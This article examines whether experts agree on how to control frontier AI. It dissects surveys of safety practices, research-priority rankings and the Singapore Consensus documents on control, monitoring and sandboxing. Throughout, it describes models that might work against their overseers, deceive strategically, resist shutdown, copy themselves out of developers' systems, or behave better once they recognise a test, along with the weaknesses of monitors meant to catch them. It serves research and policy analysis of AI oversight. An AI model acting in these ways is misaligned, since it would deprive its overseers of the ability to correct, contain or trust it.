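# Is there really expert consensus on how to control frontier AI systems?

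## What the claim of consensus says and how to test it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them, governments and outside researchers have spent several years working on ways to keep them from doing serious harm, and some of the best-known results use the word "consensus". In June 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported "broad expert consensus" on many safety practices that leading AI companies should adopt. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, put the word in its headline. In 2026, scientists, company staff and officials who had met in Singapore issued *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

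Both titles describe a real agreement. The survey respondents agreed on what companies should do, and the participants in Singapore agreed on what researchers should study. A hurried reader could mistake either title for the much larger claim that experts know how to keep a frontier AI system under control. Testing that claim requires first defining "control", because the word has more than one meaning in this literature and writers switch between them.

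### Alignment and the two meanings of control

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues aims they did not intend, which can happen without any dramatic failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes an experiment with an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human help. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than collect the coin. Nobody could have detected this during training, because both aims produced the same behaviour.

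In the narrow sense, control means measures that should prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system is misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that perfectly shares its developers' objectives stays controllable, but control does not require this, since good enough safety measures might still contain a misaligned system. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also uses the narrow meaning, describing control protocols as safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". A filter that stops people from getting weapon recipes out of a chatbot is not control in this sense, because developers design it to guard against the person typing and not to withstand a model that is intentionally working against them.

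In the wide sense, control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it, as the glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it. Content filters, usage logs and off switches all fit this definition. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that alignment alone cannot make AI safe, uses the related term "controllability" for properties that developers should build into a system from the start, such as the ability to be interrupted and audited.

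These differences affect how settled the subject looks. Bengio and colleagues write that tools for monitoring AI systems and intervening are widely used and often effective, but elsewhere in the same report they call the field of AI control "nascent". Both can be true, because the first claim is about control in the wide sense and the second is about control in the narrow sense.

Researchers even define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk and colleagues use a much broader definition, which is met as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

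Monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning for signs of harm. Many current models reason step by step in a text called the chain of thought before they answer or act. Monitorability is how well a monitor, often another AI model, can detect harmful behaviour from what a model writes and does, especially from its chain of thought. Researchers call a model trusted if they judge it unlikely to undermine oversight on purpose, and untrusted if they cannot rule that out, so an untrusted model may be harmless. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an AI system's actions from affecting anything outside it.

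A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards, published at release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a system inside the company, often before its public release.

### Four questions inside one claim

The statement that experts agree on how to control frontier AI contains at least four questions:

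1. Do experts agree that a kind of safeguard should exist?
2. Do they agree on which method to use?
3. Do they agree that it works on today's models?
4. Do they agree that it will be enough for stronger ones?

On monitoring, for example, almost everyone answers yes to the first question. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that the leading companies should closely monitor their deployed systems and how people use them. Few people would argue that a company should release a powerful system and then not monitor it.

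The second question is harder because monitoring requires choosing what to watch. Bengio and colleagues list the hardware, users' interactions, the text going in and out, the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, and each option has a weakness. Human reviewers cannot keep up with a chat service that has millions of users, and they tend to trust the machine more than they should. Tools that read a model's internal computations are not yet reliable. Two people who both "strongly agree" with monitoring may have quite different systems in mind, and each might think the other's is nearly useless.

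Bengio and colleagues find that monitoring can currently prevent many unintentional harms but does worse against attackers who tailor their attacks to the safeguard. A model that tries to evade its overseers poses a different problem from either. UK AISI wrote in *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) that frontier developers had put only minimal control protocols in place, and that this was "arguably" sufficient for the capabilities models had then.

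UK AISI did not expect those protocols to scale to systems far more capable of subverting them. A day later, its alignment team wrote more bluntly, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks).

So one institute, with a team that works on control full time, answers yes to the first question, "arguably" to the third and no to the fourth. These answers are consistent, because control can be worth pursuing and adequate for today's systems but may not be enough for the more capable ones expected later. The institute is working on better control protocols. For systems that might defeat any such protocol, it is also studying whether developers can prevent them from attempting harm in the first place.

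Other experts are less worried. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider catastrophic loss of control implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Only the second group is answering yes to the fourth question. Someone who doubts that very capable systems will ever arrive may have no opinion about whether monitoring could keep one under control. A poll that asked only how worried people are would not distinguish the two groups.

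The answer to the third question also depends on the date. When UK AISI wrote about current models, it meant those of spring 2025, and some of the "future" systems it had in mind may now be on sale. An expert's yes from that spring needs to be reassessed before it is applied to the models of December 2026.

### Who counts as an expert

Company staff know things that outsiders do not, such as how a safeguard runs in practice and what an unreleased model can do, but they also work for the firms whose safeguards are in question. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, they endorsed the proposed practices more strongly than academics did. The averages alone cannot show whether this is because they know the technology better or because their employers had already adopted some of the practices.

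Safety researchers have thought longest about models that work against their overseers. But people tend to enter that field because they already think the risk is real, so a poll of safety researchers leaves out many of those who consider the work unnecessary. A poll of AI researchers in general includes these sceptics, but it also includes many people who have never built or tested a safeguard, and their opinion should probably count for less on the second question, about methods. Academics can belong to either group, and the survey category "academia" doesn't show which.

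Another test is whether the documents cited as evidence of consensus share contributors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took part in the survey by Schuett and colleagues and was a senior adviser on the report by Bengio and colleagues. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took part in the survey and informally reviewed the report. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field and is not improper, but it means that the two documents are not independent evidence when they agree.

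### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey records how individuals separately respond to statements that someone else wrote. It is about the most direct evidence possible on the first question, but it is second-hand evidence on the third, because a respondent's belief that a safeguard works is only as reliable as the tests the respondent has seen.

People with different views who negotiate or jointly write a report settle on wording that enough of them can accept, and it may be nobody's first choice. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that their report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated a panel of advisers, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to take up. The report's conclusion describes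 a high degree of convergence on core findings, but one of those findings is that current risk management techniques are insufficient. The contributors differ on how far current safeguards will prove adequate.

In most frontier safety frameworks, a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and they note that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. These frameworks are decent evidence that companies accept, at least in public, that safeguards should exist, but much weaker evidence that a given safeguard is running as described or would work.

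Outside tests come closest to answering the third question, because someone other than the developer tries out the model or safeguard and reports what happened. Even then, much depends on the test. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the property's full scope, and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment. Three of them scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote. A single mark of "insufficient" was enough to class a study as speculative.

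No study did well on the last of those checks. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence from models available up to mid-2025, which they define as a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Some grades were also unstable. The grade for situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, ranged from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring.

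These studies tested models, not safeguards, but the same checks apply to tests of a monitor or a sandbox, and the last check is likely to cause the most trouble there too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. If a monitor catches everything in the laboratory, the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would in real use.

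Getting from a test result to confidence therefore takes an argument. UK AISI sketched one for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company that might leak sensitive information. The argument holds only if three things are true: the testers drew out the model's full ability to leak, the safeguards work at least as well in use as they did in the test, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from what they measured. Two experts can accept the same test results and still disagree about the second or third. For a model that does not exist yet, there are no test results, so the fourth question rests on extrapolation and argument alone.

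### How capable AI agents are in late 2026

How soon the fourth question turns into the third depends on how fast AI agents improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this by the length of task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success. The usual headline figure is the task length at which the agent succeeds about half the time. As of January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR staff member.

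Bengio and colleagues put the average doubling time since 2019 at seven months. At that rate, five-hour tasks in January become roughly fourteen-hour tasks by December, and the strongest agents of December 2026, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They counted the lack of sustained autonomous operation among the reasons why loss of control was beyond current systems, but that reason is now weaker.

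The agents also work in more sensitive places than before. Developers first use their most capable models internally, to help build new models and to automate parts of safety testing and oversight. UK AISI focuses its control research on this setting because an AI system inside a frontier developer may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure, which would give it a unique opportunity to cause a loss of control.

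## How to read surveys that find agreement on safety practices

Most claims that experts agree on AI safety practices go back to two surveys. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts what the leading AI companies should do. This is the full paper behind the "broad expert consensus" headline. A year and a half later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce certain large-scale risks. (Risto Uuk also led the 2026 review of loss-of-control evidence described earlier, which is a separate work.)

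Both surveys long predate today's models. Schuett and colleagues collected their answers between 26 April and 8 May 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. At the seven-month doubling time given earlier, the length of task that AI agents can handle has grown about seventyfold since then, and about twelvefold since November 2024. This growth makes opinions on whether a safeguard works much more outdated than opinions on whether companies should have one.

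### What the 2023 respondents agreed on

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to take their survey. Respondents rated statements about what "AGI labs" (the survey's term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) should do. The scale ran from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2), with an "I don't know" option. Thirty of the 50 statements were compulsory, and only 36 to 39 people answered each of the other 20. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

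All 50 statements got positive average scores, and the overall average was 1.39. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings.

The best-supported statement was that companies should take extensive measures to identify and evaluate risks from powerful models before deploying them. Of the 51 respondents, 47 strongly agreed, three somewhat agreed and one was neutral. Six other practices also reached 50 out of 51:

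- tests for dangerous capabilities
- outside audits of models
- safety restrictions on deployed models
- outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- monitoring of deployed systems
- internal review of research before publication

The only statement without majority support was that companies should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. Of 38 people, 16 agreed, 11 were neutral, six didn't know and only five disagreed. The most disputed statement was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, with 21 of 37 in favour and six against. It may have met more opposition because it would have forced companies to hold back models.

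This survey has two 98% figures that are easy to confuse. One is the share of practices with majority support (49 of 50), and the other is the share of respondents who supported each of the top practices (50 of 51).

The second figure is also easy to misread. Schuett and colleagues wrote that 98% of respondents agreed that companies should set safety restrictions and conduct risk assessments, capability evaluations, audits and red teaming. This is true of each practice separately. For each one, a single respondent did not agree, being neutral on risk assessments and safety restrictions, somewhat against audits, strongly against red teaming, and unsure about capability evaluations. If that was a different person each time, only 46 of the 51 respondents, or 90%, agreed with the whole list.

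The number loses more context when other papers cite it. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study of red teaming, cites the result as what "98% of leading AGI experts" thought in one survey. That 98% was 50 people, which a reader could not tell from the sentence.

### Did company staff really agree more?

Company staff made up 25 of the 51 respondents. (The paper's figure of 43.9% is their share of all the sectors ticked, since respondents could tick more than one.) Schuett and colleagues reported that company staff gave the highest average rating, 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They thought this might mean that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

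This result is less reliable than it looks because it doesn't match the sector breakdown at the back of the same paper. Averaging the 50 scores listed there for each group gives 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. On the 30 compulsory statements, academics are clearly ahead, at 1.61 to 1.42. The breakdown covers 11 academics rather than 13, which could explain some of the change in their average. It can't explain the change for company staff, because both figures cover 25 of them.

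Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Schuett and colleagues withheld the demographic data to protect respondents' anonymity. Until someone explains the mismatch, it seems safest to say that all three groups agreed with the list to a similar degree.

The breakdown shows a pattern that isn't visible in the overall averages. Company staff agreed less strongly than everyone else with pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91), registering large training runs with a government body (0.87 against 1.32), and notifying such a body before deployment (0.55 against 1.23). They agreed much more strongly with letting researchers from other companies examine a model before release (1.22 against 0.25). None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with groups this small. The pattern is therefore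 only a hint that company staff were somewhat less supportive of practices that gave governments a say or required work to stop.

### What the 2024 survey adds

In 2024, Uuk and colleagues surveyed a wider range of people, including specialists in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination as well as AI safety. They invited 303 experts and 76 replied. Only six of the respondents (7.9%) came from industry, so the survey provides very little evidence of what companies think, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with the 2023 sample.

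Respondents judged the 27 measures against four kinds of risk, which correspond to the four specialisms other than AI safety. Three measures stood out:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- third-party audits of models before deployment
- risk assessments before deployment

In all four risk areas, more than 60% of respondents agreed that each of these three measures would be effective. More than 40% included each one in their preferred combination of measures.

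The 2023 question was whether companies should adopt a safety practice, and the 2024 question was whether the practice would reduce a particular risk. A person can easily answer yes to the first and "I'm not sure" to the second, so the drop from 98% to figures starting at 60% shouldn't be read as a sign that people lost confidence in these practices.

Outside audits and risk assessments ranked near the top in both surveys, even though company staff made up about half of one sample and hardly any of the other. This is decent evidence that support for them doesn't depend on who was surveyed. But the surveys aren't fully independent, because Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked on both and some of the named respondents took part in both.

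### How few of the questions concern control

Neither survey covers much about control in the narrow sense. The 2023 list has one statement that clearly fits and a few others that might, depending on how a company carried them out.

| Statement in the 2023 survey | Agreed | Bearing on a model that works against its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by "boxing or air-gapping" | 41 of 51 | Direct |
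| Have and practise an emergency response plan, which might include switching systems off | 49 of 51 | Partial: the plan may assume that the system doesn't resist |
| Set appropriate safety restrictions, for example on internet access | 50 of 51 | Partial: the other examples restrict users |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 28 of 36 | Indirect: it calls for a risk assessment before internal use |

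The containment statement ranked 33rd of the 50 by average score. Three people disagreed with it, four were neutral and three did not know. Its 80% approval rate is still high, but that figure, not the 98%, is the survey's evidence of consensus on *control*.

The popular statement on monitoring doesn't really belong in the table, because it is about whether companies should monitor how people use deployed systems and how those systems affect society. None of the 50 statements mentions using one AI model to monitor another, reading a model's chain of thought, or testing a safeguard against a model that is trying to get past it.

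Schuett and colleagues also asked respondents to name practices missing from the list, and received 50 more. Only one respondent suggested that AI systems working together should communicate in English, and that companies should log what the systems write so that people can analyse it after an incident. This suggestion is closer to today's debates than anything in the survey itself.

The 2024 survey contains even less, because none of its ratings directly concern control in the narrow sense. Loss of control was not one of its four risk areas, so respondents rated every measure against some other kind of harm. One of the 27 measures was input and output filtering, which screens what users type and what a model replies. Respondents who rated it highly gave no opinion on whether filters would stop a misaligned model from sabotaging its developer's code. The same is true of audits and incident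 reports.

### How the wording shapes the result

Many of the 2023 statements contain a word vague enough that people with opposite views can agree. Under these statements, companies should set "appropriate" restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and contain models with "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. A respondent who believes that no model will ever be dangerous enough to need containing can strongly agree with the containment statement, and so can one who believes that several already are, because the statement doesn't define "sufficiently dangerous".

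Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract framing had raised agreement. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of widely supported practices later. They also pointed out that the statements gave no dates, so some respondents may have pictured companies acting immediately and others as they approach artificial general intelligence.

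The survey found less agreement on specific ways to restrict deployment than on the general goal. 82% of respondents strongly agreed that companies should set appropriate safety restrictions on deployed models, but only 49% strongly agreed with releasing models in stages, and 45% with offering powerful models only through an online interface that the company controls. The statement about online interfaces was worded more softly than the rest of the list (companies should "strongly consider" it), and Schuett and colleagues thought it would otherwise have received less agreement. They suspected that respondents held back because the best deployment strategy depends on circumstances. That would mean respondents agreed on the goal but wanted to know more before agreeing on a method, and one would expect the same with control.

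In 2024, Uuk and colleagues instead asked respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. This makes sense for comparing options that a legislature might choose between. Without that assumption, one respondent might rate a measure low because they thought it was a bad idea, while another might think it was a good idea but expect companies to implement it badly.

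But assuming that a practice will be carried out well removes most of what could go wrong. Suppose an expert thinks that a well-executed audit would catch 80% of dangerous flaws, that a poor one would catch none, and that companies will get a good audit about half the time. This expert should expect audits to catch only 40% of the flaws in practice, but the survey would record only a high rating for well-executed audits.

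The 2023 survey addresses only the first of the four questions set out earlier. The 2024 survey comes closer to addressing the third, but it covers only an ideal version of each measure, used against other risks.

### What 98% means when 41 people didn't answer

Even on the question the 2023 survey does address, its headline figure covers only the people who replied. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 41 did not reply.

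For the statement on risk assessment before deployment, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. There are two extreme cases:

- If none of the 41 others agreed, the share among everyone invited would be 50 out of 92, or 54%.
- If all of them agreed, it would be 91 out of 92, or 99%.

The survey alone can't rule out any share between these two extremes. The low end is very unlikely for this statement, since it would mean that none of the 41 experts who didn't respond support checking powerful models for risks before release. If half of them agreed, the overall share would be 77%, and if 80% of them did, it would be 90%. These figures depend on an assumption about the experts who didn't respond, whereas "98%" sounds like a measurement of the field.

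The same arithmetic shows which results are solid. A practice with at least 47 supporters has a majority of all 92 experts invited, whatever the 41 who didn't respond think. Of the 50 practices, 16 pass this test, including risk assessments, capability evaluations, outside audits, red teaming, monitoring, emergency plans and pausing development when a model proves sufficiently dangerous. Containment had only 41 supporters, so it does not pass, and its support among all 92 could be anywhere from 45% to 89%.

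The 2024 survey is weaker by this measure. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people and 76 took part, so even a unanimous answer would show only that at least 25% of those invited agreed.

### What the critics said and what survives

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators examine the 2023 paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both rated it highly and found it valuable for policy, and that one evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. The evaluators also raised several objections.

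The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may have been over-represented in the survey. Schuett and colleagues had largely conceded this in their paper. They wrote that they had looked for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, that their list probably favoured people they knew, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. They defended the sample on the grounds that the field is small and the 92 people invited included many of its leading experts. That defence holds for claims about specialists in AI safety and governance, but not for claims about AI researchers in general or about safety engineers from industries such as aviation, whom Schuett and colleagues suggested including next time.

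The evaluators also questioned the choice of statements. Schuett and colleagues took some of them from what AI companies were already doing or planning, and about half of the people who rated them worked at such companies. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, a post that collects the main criticisms, raises the concern that companies may simply have been agreeing with themselves. The result for red teaming fits this concern, since it was already common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and came near the top. But outside audits did just as well, even though OpenAI was the only company for which Schuett and colleagues could find a public plan to commission them at the time. Academics and civil society also rated audits slightly higher than company staff did. So circularity probably inflated some scores, but it can't explain the whole result.

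The most important objection for control is about trade-offs. The evaluators noted that the statements captured agreement in principle, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. Nobody knows, because the survey did not attach downsides to any of the practices or ask people for their reasons. Control measures tend to involve this kind of trade-off. Cutting an AI agent off from the internet, or having a person check its actions, makes it slower and less useful, and much of an expert's view on control is about how much speed and usefulness to give up.

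Finally, the evaluators doubted that the results could support the paper's conclusion that companies need to improve their risk management. This seems right about the ratings, which record what respondents wanted and not what companies were doing. But Schuett and colleagues also searched for public information and found no sign that the companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, which gives the conclusion some separate support.

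The survey supports a fairly modest conclusion. In spring 2023, most of a hand-picked group of specialists supported at least 16 safety practices in general terms, and the supporters included both company staff and outsiders. This was worth knowing when few of these practices were standard, but it doesn't show whether they work.

### Nobody seems to have repeated either survey

The Unjournal post called for a follow-up with more careful sample selection and question design. As of December 2026, neither survey appears to have been repeated, although two newer studies are similar enough that people may cite them as repeats.

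For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks rather than individual safeguards. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if organisations and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards, and above 10% with "pragmatic mitigations". This suggests they expected safeguards to reduce the risk, but not by enough. The estimates don't show which safeguards they had in mind, and the dangerous capabilities category covers misuse and accidents as well as misaligned systems.

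The study also used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's answers over several rounds and can revise their own. Any agreement they reach comes partly from the discussion, so it isn't directly comparable with agreement in a survey that people answer alone.

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used the same method with 24 US-based experts. They included loss of human control among the harms but asked about laws and policies, so their results concern what governments might do, not which technical safeguards work.

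To support a claim of consensus on control, a survey would have to be much more specific than any of these. Researchers could ask experts how likely a particular monitoring set-up is to catch a current model that is trying to sabotage its developer's code, and how much delay or expense they would accept to use it. Experts might well agree on the answers, but nobody has yet published a survey with such questions.

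## What agreement on research priorities shows

The surveys covered so far were about what companies should do or which measures would reduce risk. People also cite documents on what experts think researchers should study as evidence of consensus on control. These documents come closer to actual methods, since a research agenda has to name particular problems. But experts can agree that a problem needs research without knowing how to solve it. When they agree on this, it is usually because nobody has solved the problem yet, as with Alzheimer's disease.

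Two experts can also list the same research, such as work on monitoring, as a priority for opposite reasons. One might expect monitoring to work after a few more years of effort, while the other expects it to fail and wants to find out before companies depend on it.

### What specialists would fund first

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 in technical AI safety and security. They collected the answers between December 2024 and March 2025 and published the results in May. For each area, respondents scored two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

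- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The "promise" of an area is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25.

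One of the areas was "oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents", which means building automated tools to track what AI agents do. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents.) Nine people rated it, giving average scores of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. The product of these scores, 19.7, put it in fourth place. The three areas above it were about forecasting or testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour, not about safeguards.

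Control in the narrow sense had its own entry, "control mechanisms for untrusted models", which ranked 15th with a score of 17 (4.00 × 4.25). Its four raters gave it the lowest importance score in the top 15 but one of the highest tractability scores. O'Brien and colleagues note that it overlaps with agent monitoring, so the gap between their rankings may not mean much.

The first statement had respondents imagine that researchers had succeeded, and the second had them judge how much progress more money would buy. Their answers therefore don't show whether they thought today's methods work. Monitoring's high tractability score suggests that these nine people thought a lot of useful work remained, since extra money would achieve little if the work were already finished.

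### How much weight the ranking can bear

Respondents gave 546 assessments, about ten per person but only about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and some of the others barely had enough ratings to qualify. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, rests on three importance ratings, all 5. If one of those three people had answered 3, it would have dropped to sixth.

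Monitoring's rank is less sensitive to a single rater's score. If one of its nine raters had scored its tractability two points lower, it would have fallen only from fourth to fifth.

The larger problem is that respondents rated the areas they knew best. The team invited 515 people, mainly those who had written key papers in each area, and about one in ten took part. Someone who has spent years on monitoring will tend to think that monitoring matters and that another $10 million would help. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this bias and hoped it would be similar across areas. If so, it would inflate the scores more than it distorts their order. Given this bias, it is also not very surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures, the survey's most encouraging finding.

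The five research areas on which raters agreed most all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection, while raters disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms. This pattern is only suggestive because each area had so few raters, but it is what we would expect if experts found it easier to agree on how to look for danger than on how to respond to it.

### Important, but too hard for $10 million

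According to the survey's summary, eight areas scored well on importance and poorly on tractability, and they fall into either security engineering or understanding how models work internally. The table behind the summary has nine. The extra one is probably iterated distillation and amplification, which fits neither type.

| Research area | In plain words | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
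| Access control and interface hardening | Limiting who or what can reach a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity | Making sure nobody has tampered with the software and parts used to build a system | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | Finding out how language models reason, and where this fails | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
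| Weight security and key management | Protecting the numbers that make up a trained model | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | Running a model where outsiders can't see in and the model can't affect other systems | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Noticing that someone has altered a model or its training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say | 4.25 | 3.25 |
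| Iterated distillation and amplification | Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 |

"Not tractable" is a slightly harsh description of these scores, because 3 is neutral and only two of the nine areas fall below it. On average, the raters seem to have been unsure whether $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that these areas probably need larger, longer programmes.

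Multiplying the scores pushes such areas far down the ranking. Access control had a higher importance score than the monitoring of agents (4.75 against 4.67), but its promise score was only 13.1, a third lower. This ranking makes sense for a funder with $10 million to spend, but it can hide the result most relevant to whether experts know how to control frontier AI. Several of the areas in this table, such as access control, isolation and preventing self-exfiltration, are meant to keep a model where it is supposed to be, and any plan to contain a misaligned system would depend on them. The raters thought these areas were important but doubted that modest funding would achieve much.

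### A consensus without a vote

The best-known agreement on research priorities is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its more than 100 credited contributors come from 13 countries and include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of government AI safety institutes in the UK, Japan and South Korea. Few other AI safety documents, if any, seem to have such a wide range of contributors, including people from both American and Chinese companies.

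The draft was based on the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas. The steering committee and all the participants commented on it in writing and in person, and it was revised over several rounds. The finished document contains no vote, no count of supporters for any item and no statement from anyone who disagreed. Its conclusion mentions a high level of agreement on priorities and "some points of disagreement", but doesn't specify what these were or how many people were on each side.

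The same conclusion adds that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research. Their consensus on priorities therefore covers which topics belong on the list, but not their order. A funder choosing between monitoring and isolation would learn more from the ranking by O'Brien and colleagues, despite its faults.

The contributors also took part as individuals. Casper and Mindermann state that the contributors' views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations, so an OpenAI employee's name on the list doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

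### What the control chapter endorses and what it leaves open

The Singapore Consensus defines control in the wide sense, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. It covers the narrow sense in the second half of a short chapter, under the heading of controlling highly capable systems.

The first half covers tools that companies already use, and describes them as simple to implement and "highly useful". The second half covers systems that might try to undermine their overseers, and most of its claims are about what "could" or "might" work. The table below separates what the contributors endorse from what they treat as unproven. It includes sandboxing, which they discuss in an earlier chapter on building safe systems.

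| Measure | What the contributors endorse | What they treat as weak or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and intervention | Using them; nearly all frontier systems already have them, with varying rigour | Monitors make mistakes and are vulnerable to deliberate attack |
| Reading the chain of thought | Research on keeping it honest and readable | It does not always reflect how the model reached its decision |
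| Sandboxing | Limiting what an agent can affect, so that its mistakes stay contained | Methods of this general kind are not always reliable or practical |
| Weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones | Research on better oversight methods | They might not work on superhuman systems, and nobody has verified that the overseers are themselves aligned |
| AI systems that cannot act on their own, used to block an agent's unsafe actions | Research on using them as guardrails | Guarantees of safety are only a possibility |

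Ordinary monitoring is the only measure in this table that the chapter praises without much reservation, but the chapter gives no figures for how much harmful behaviour a monitor catches. A company could truthfully cite the chapter in support of having a monitor, but not as evidence that its monitor would catch a model that was trying to hide something.

The contributors are also wary of some of the research they recommend. They warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. Their example is research on overseeing very intelligent systems, because developers could use the same methods to build AI too capable for people to monitor reliably. So a person can agree that a topic is a priority and still worry about what companies will do with the results.

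Casper and Mindermann think that more than research is needed. They report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. For models that resist oversight, however, they say new methods are needed.

### What changed since 2025

The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), came out of a similar meeting in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its chapter on control was broader, with separate entries on off-switches, procedures for overriding a system, containment and corrigibility (designing a system so that it lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down). The 2026 chapter has none of these as separate topics, although a companion report on AI agents covers some of the same material.

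Some of the wording became more cautious between the 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues listed "AI control" set-ups that "can effectively monitor and intervene" even when an untrusted system tries to get round them. The 2026 edition omits that entry. The 2025 edition also called for research on using "trusted weaker systems" to monitor untrusted smarter ones. In 2026 this became a combination of humans and "relatively trusted" weaker systems. The 2025 edition described combining several control strategies and estimating their joint chance of success as a "promising" approach, but the 2026 edition drops the word "promising".

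The new edition also covers failures in more detail. It describes behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice, partly because models can now often tell when they are being tested. It adds society's ability to cope with failures as a fourth main area of research, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

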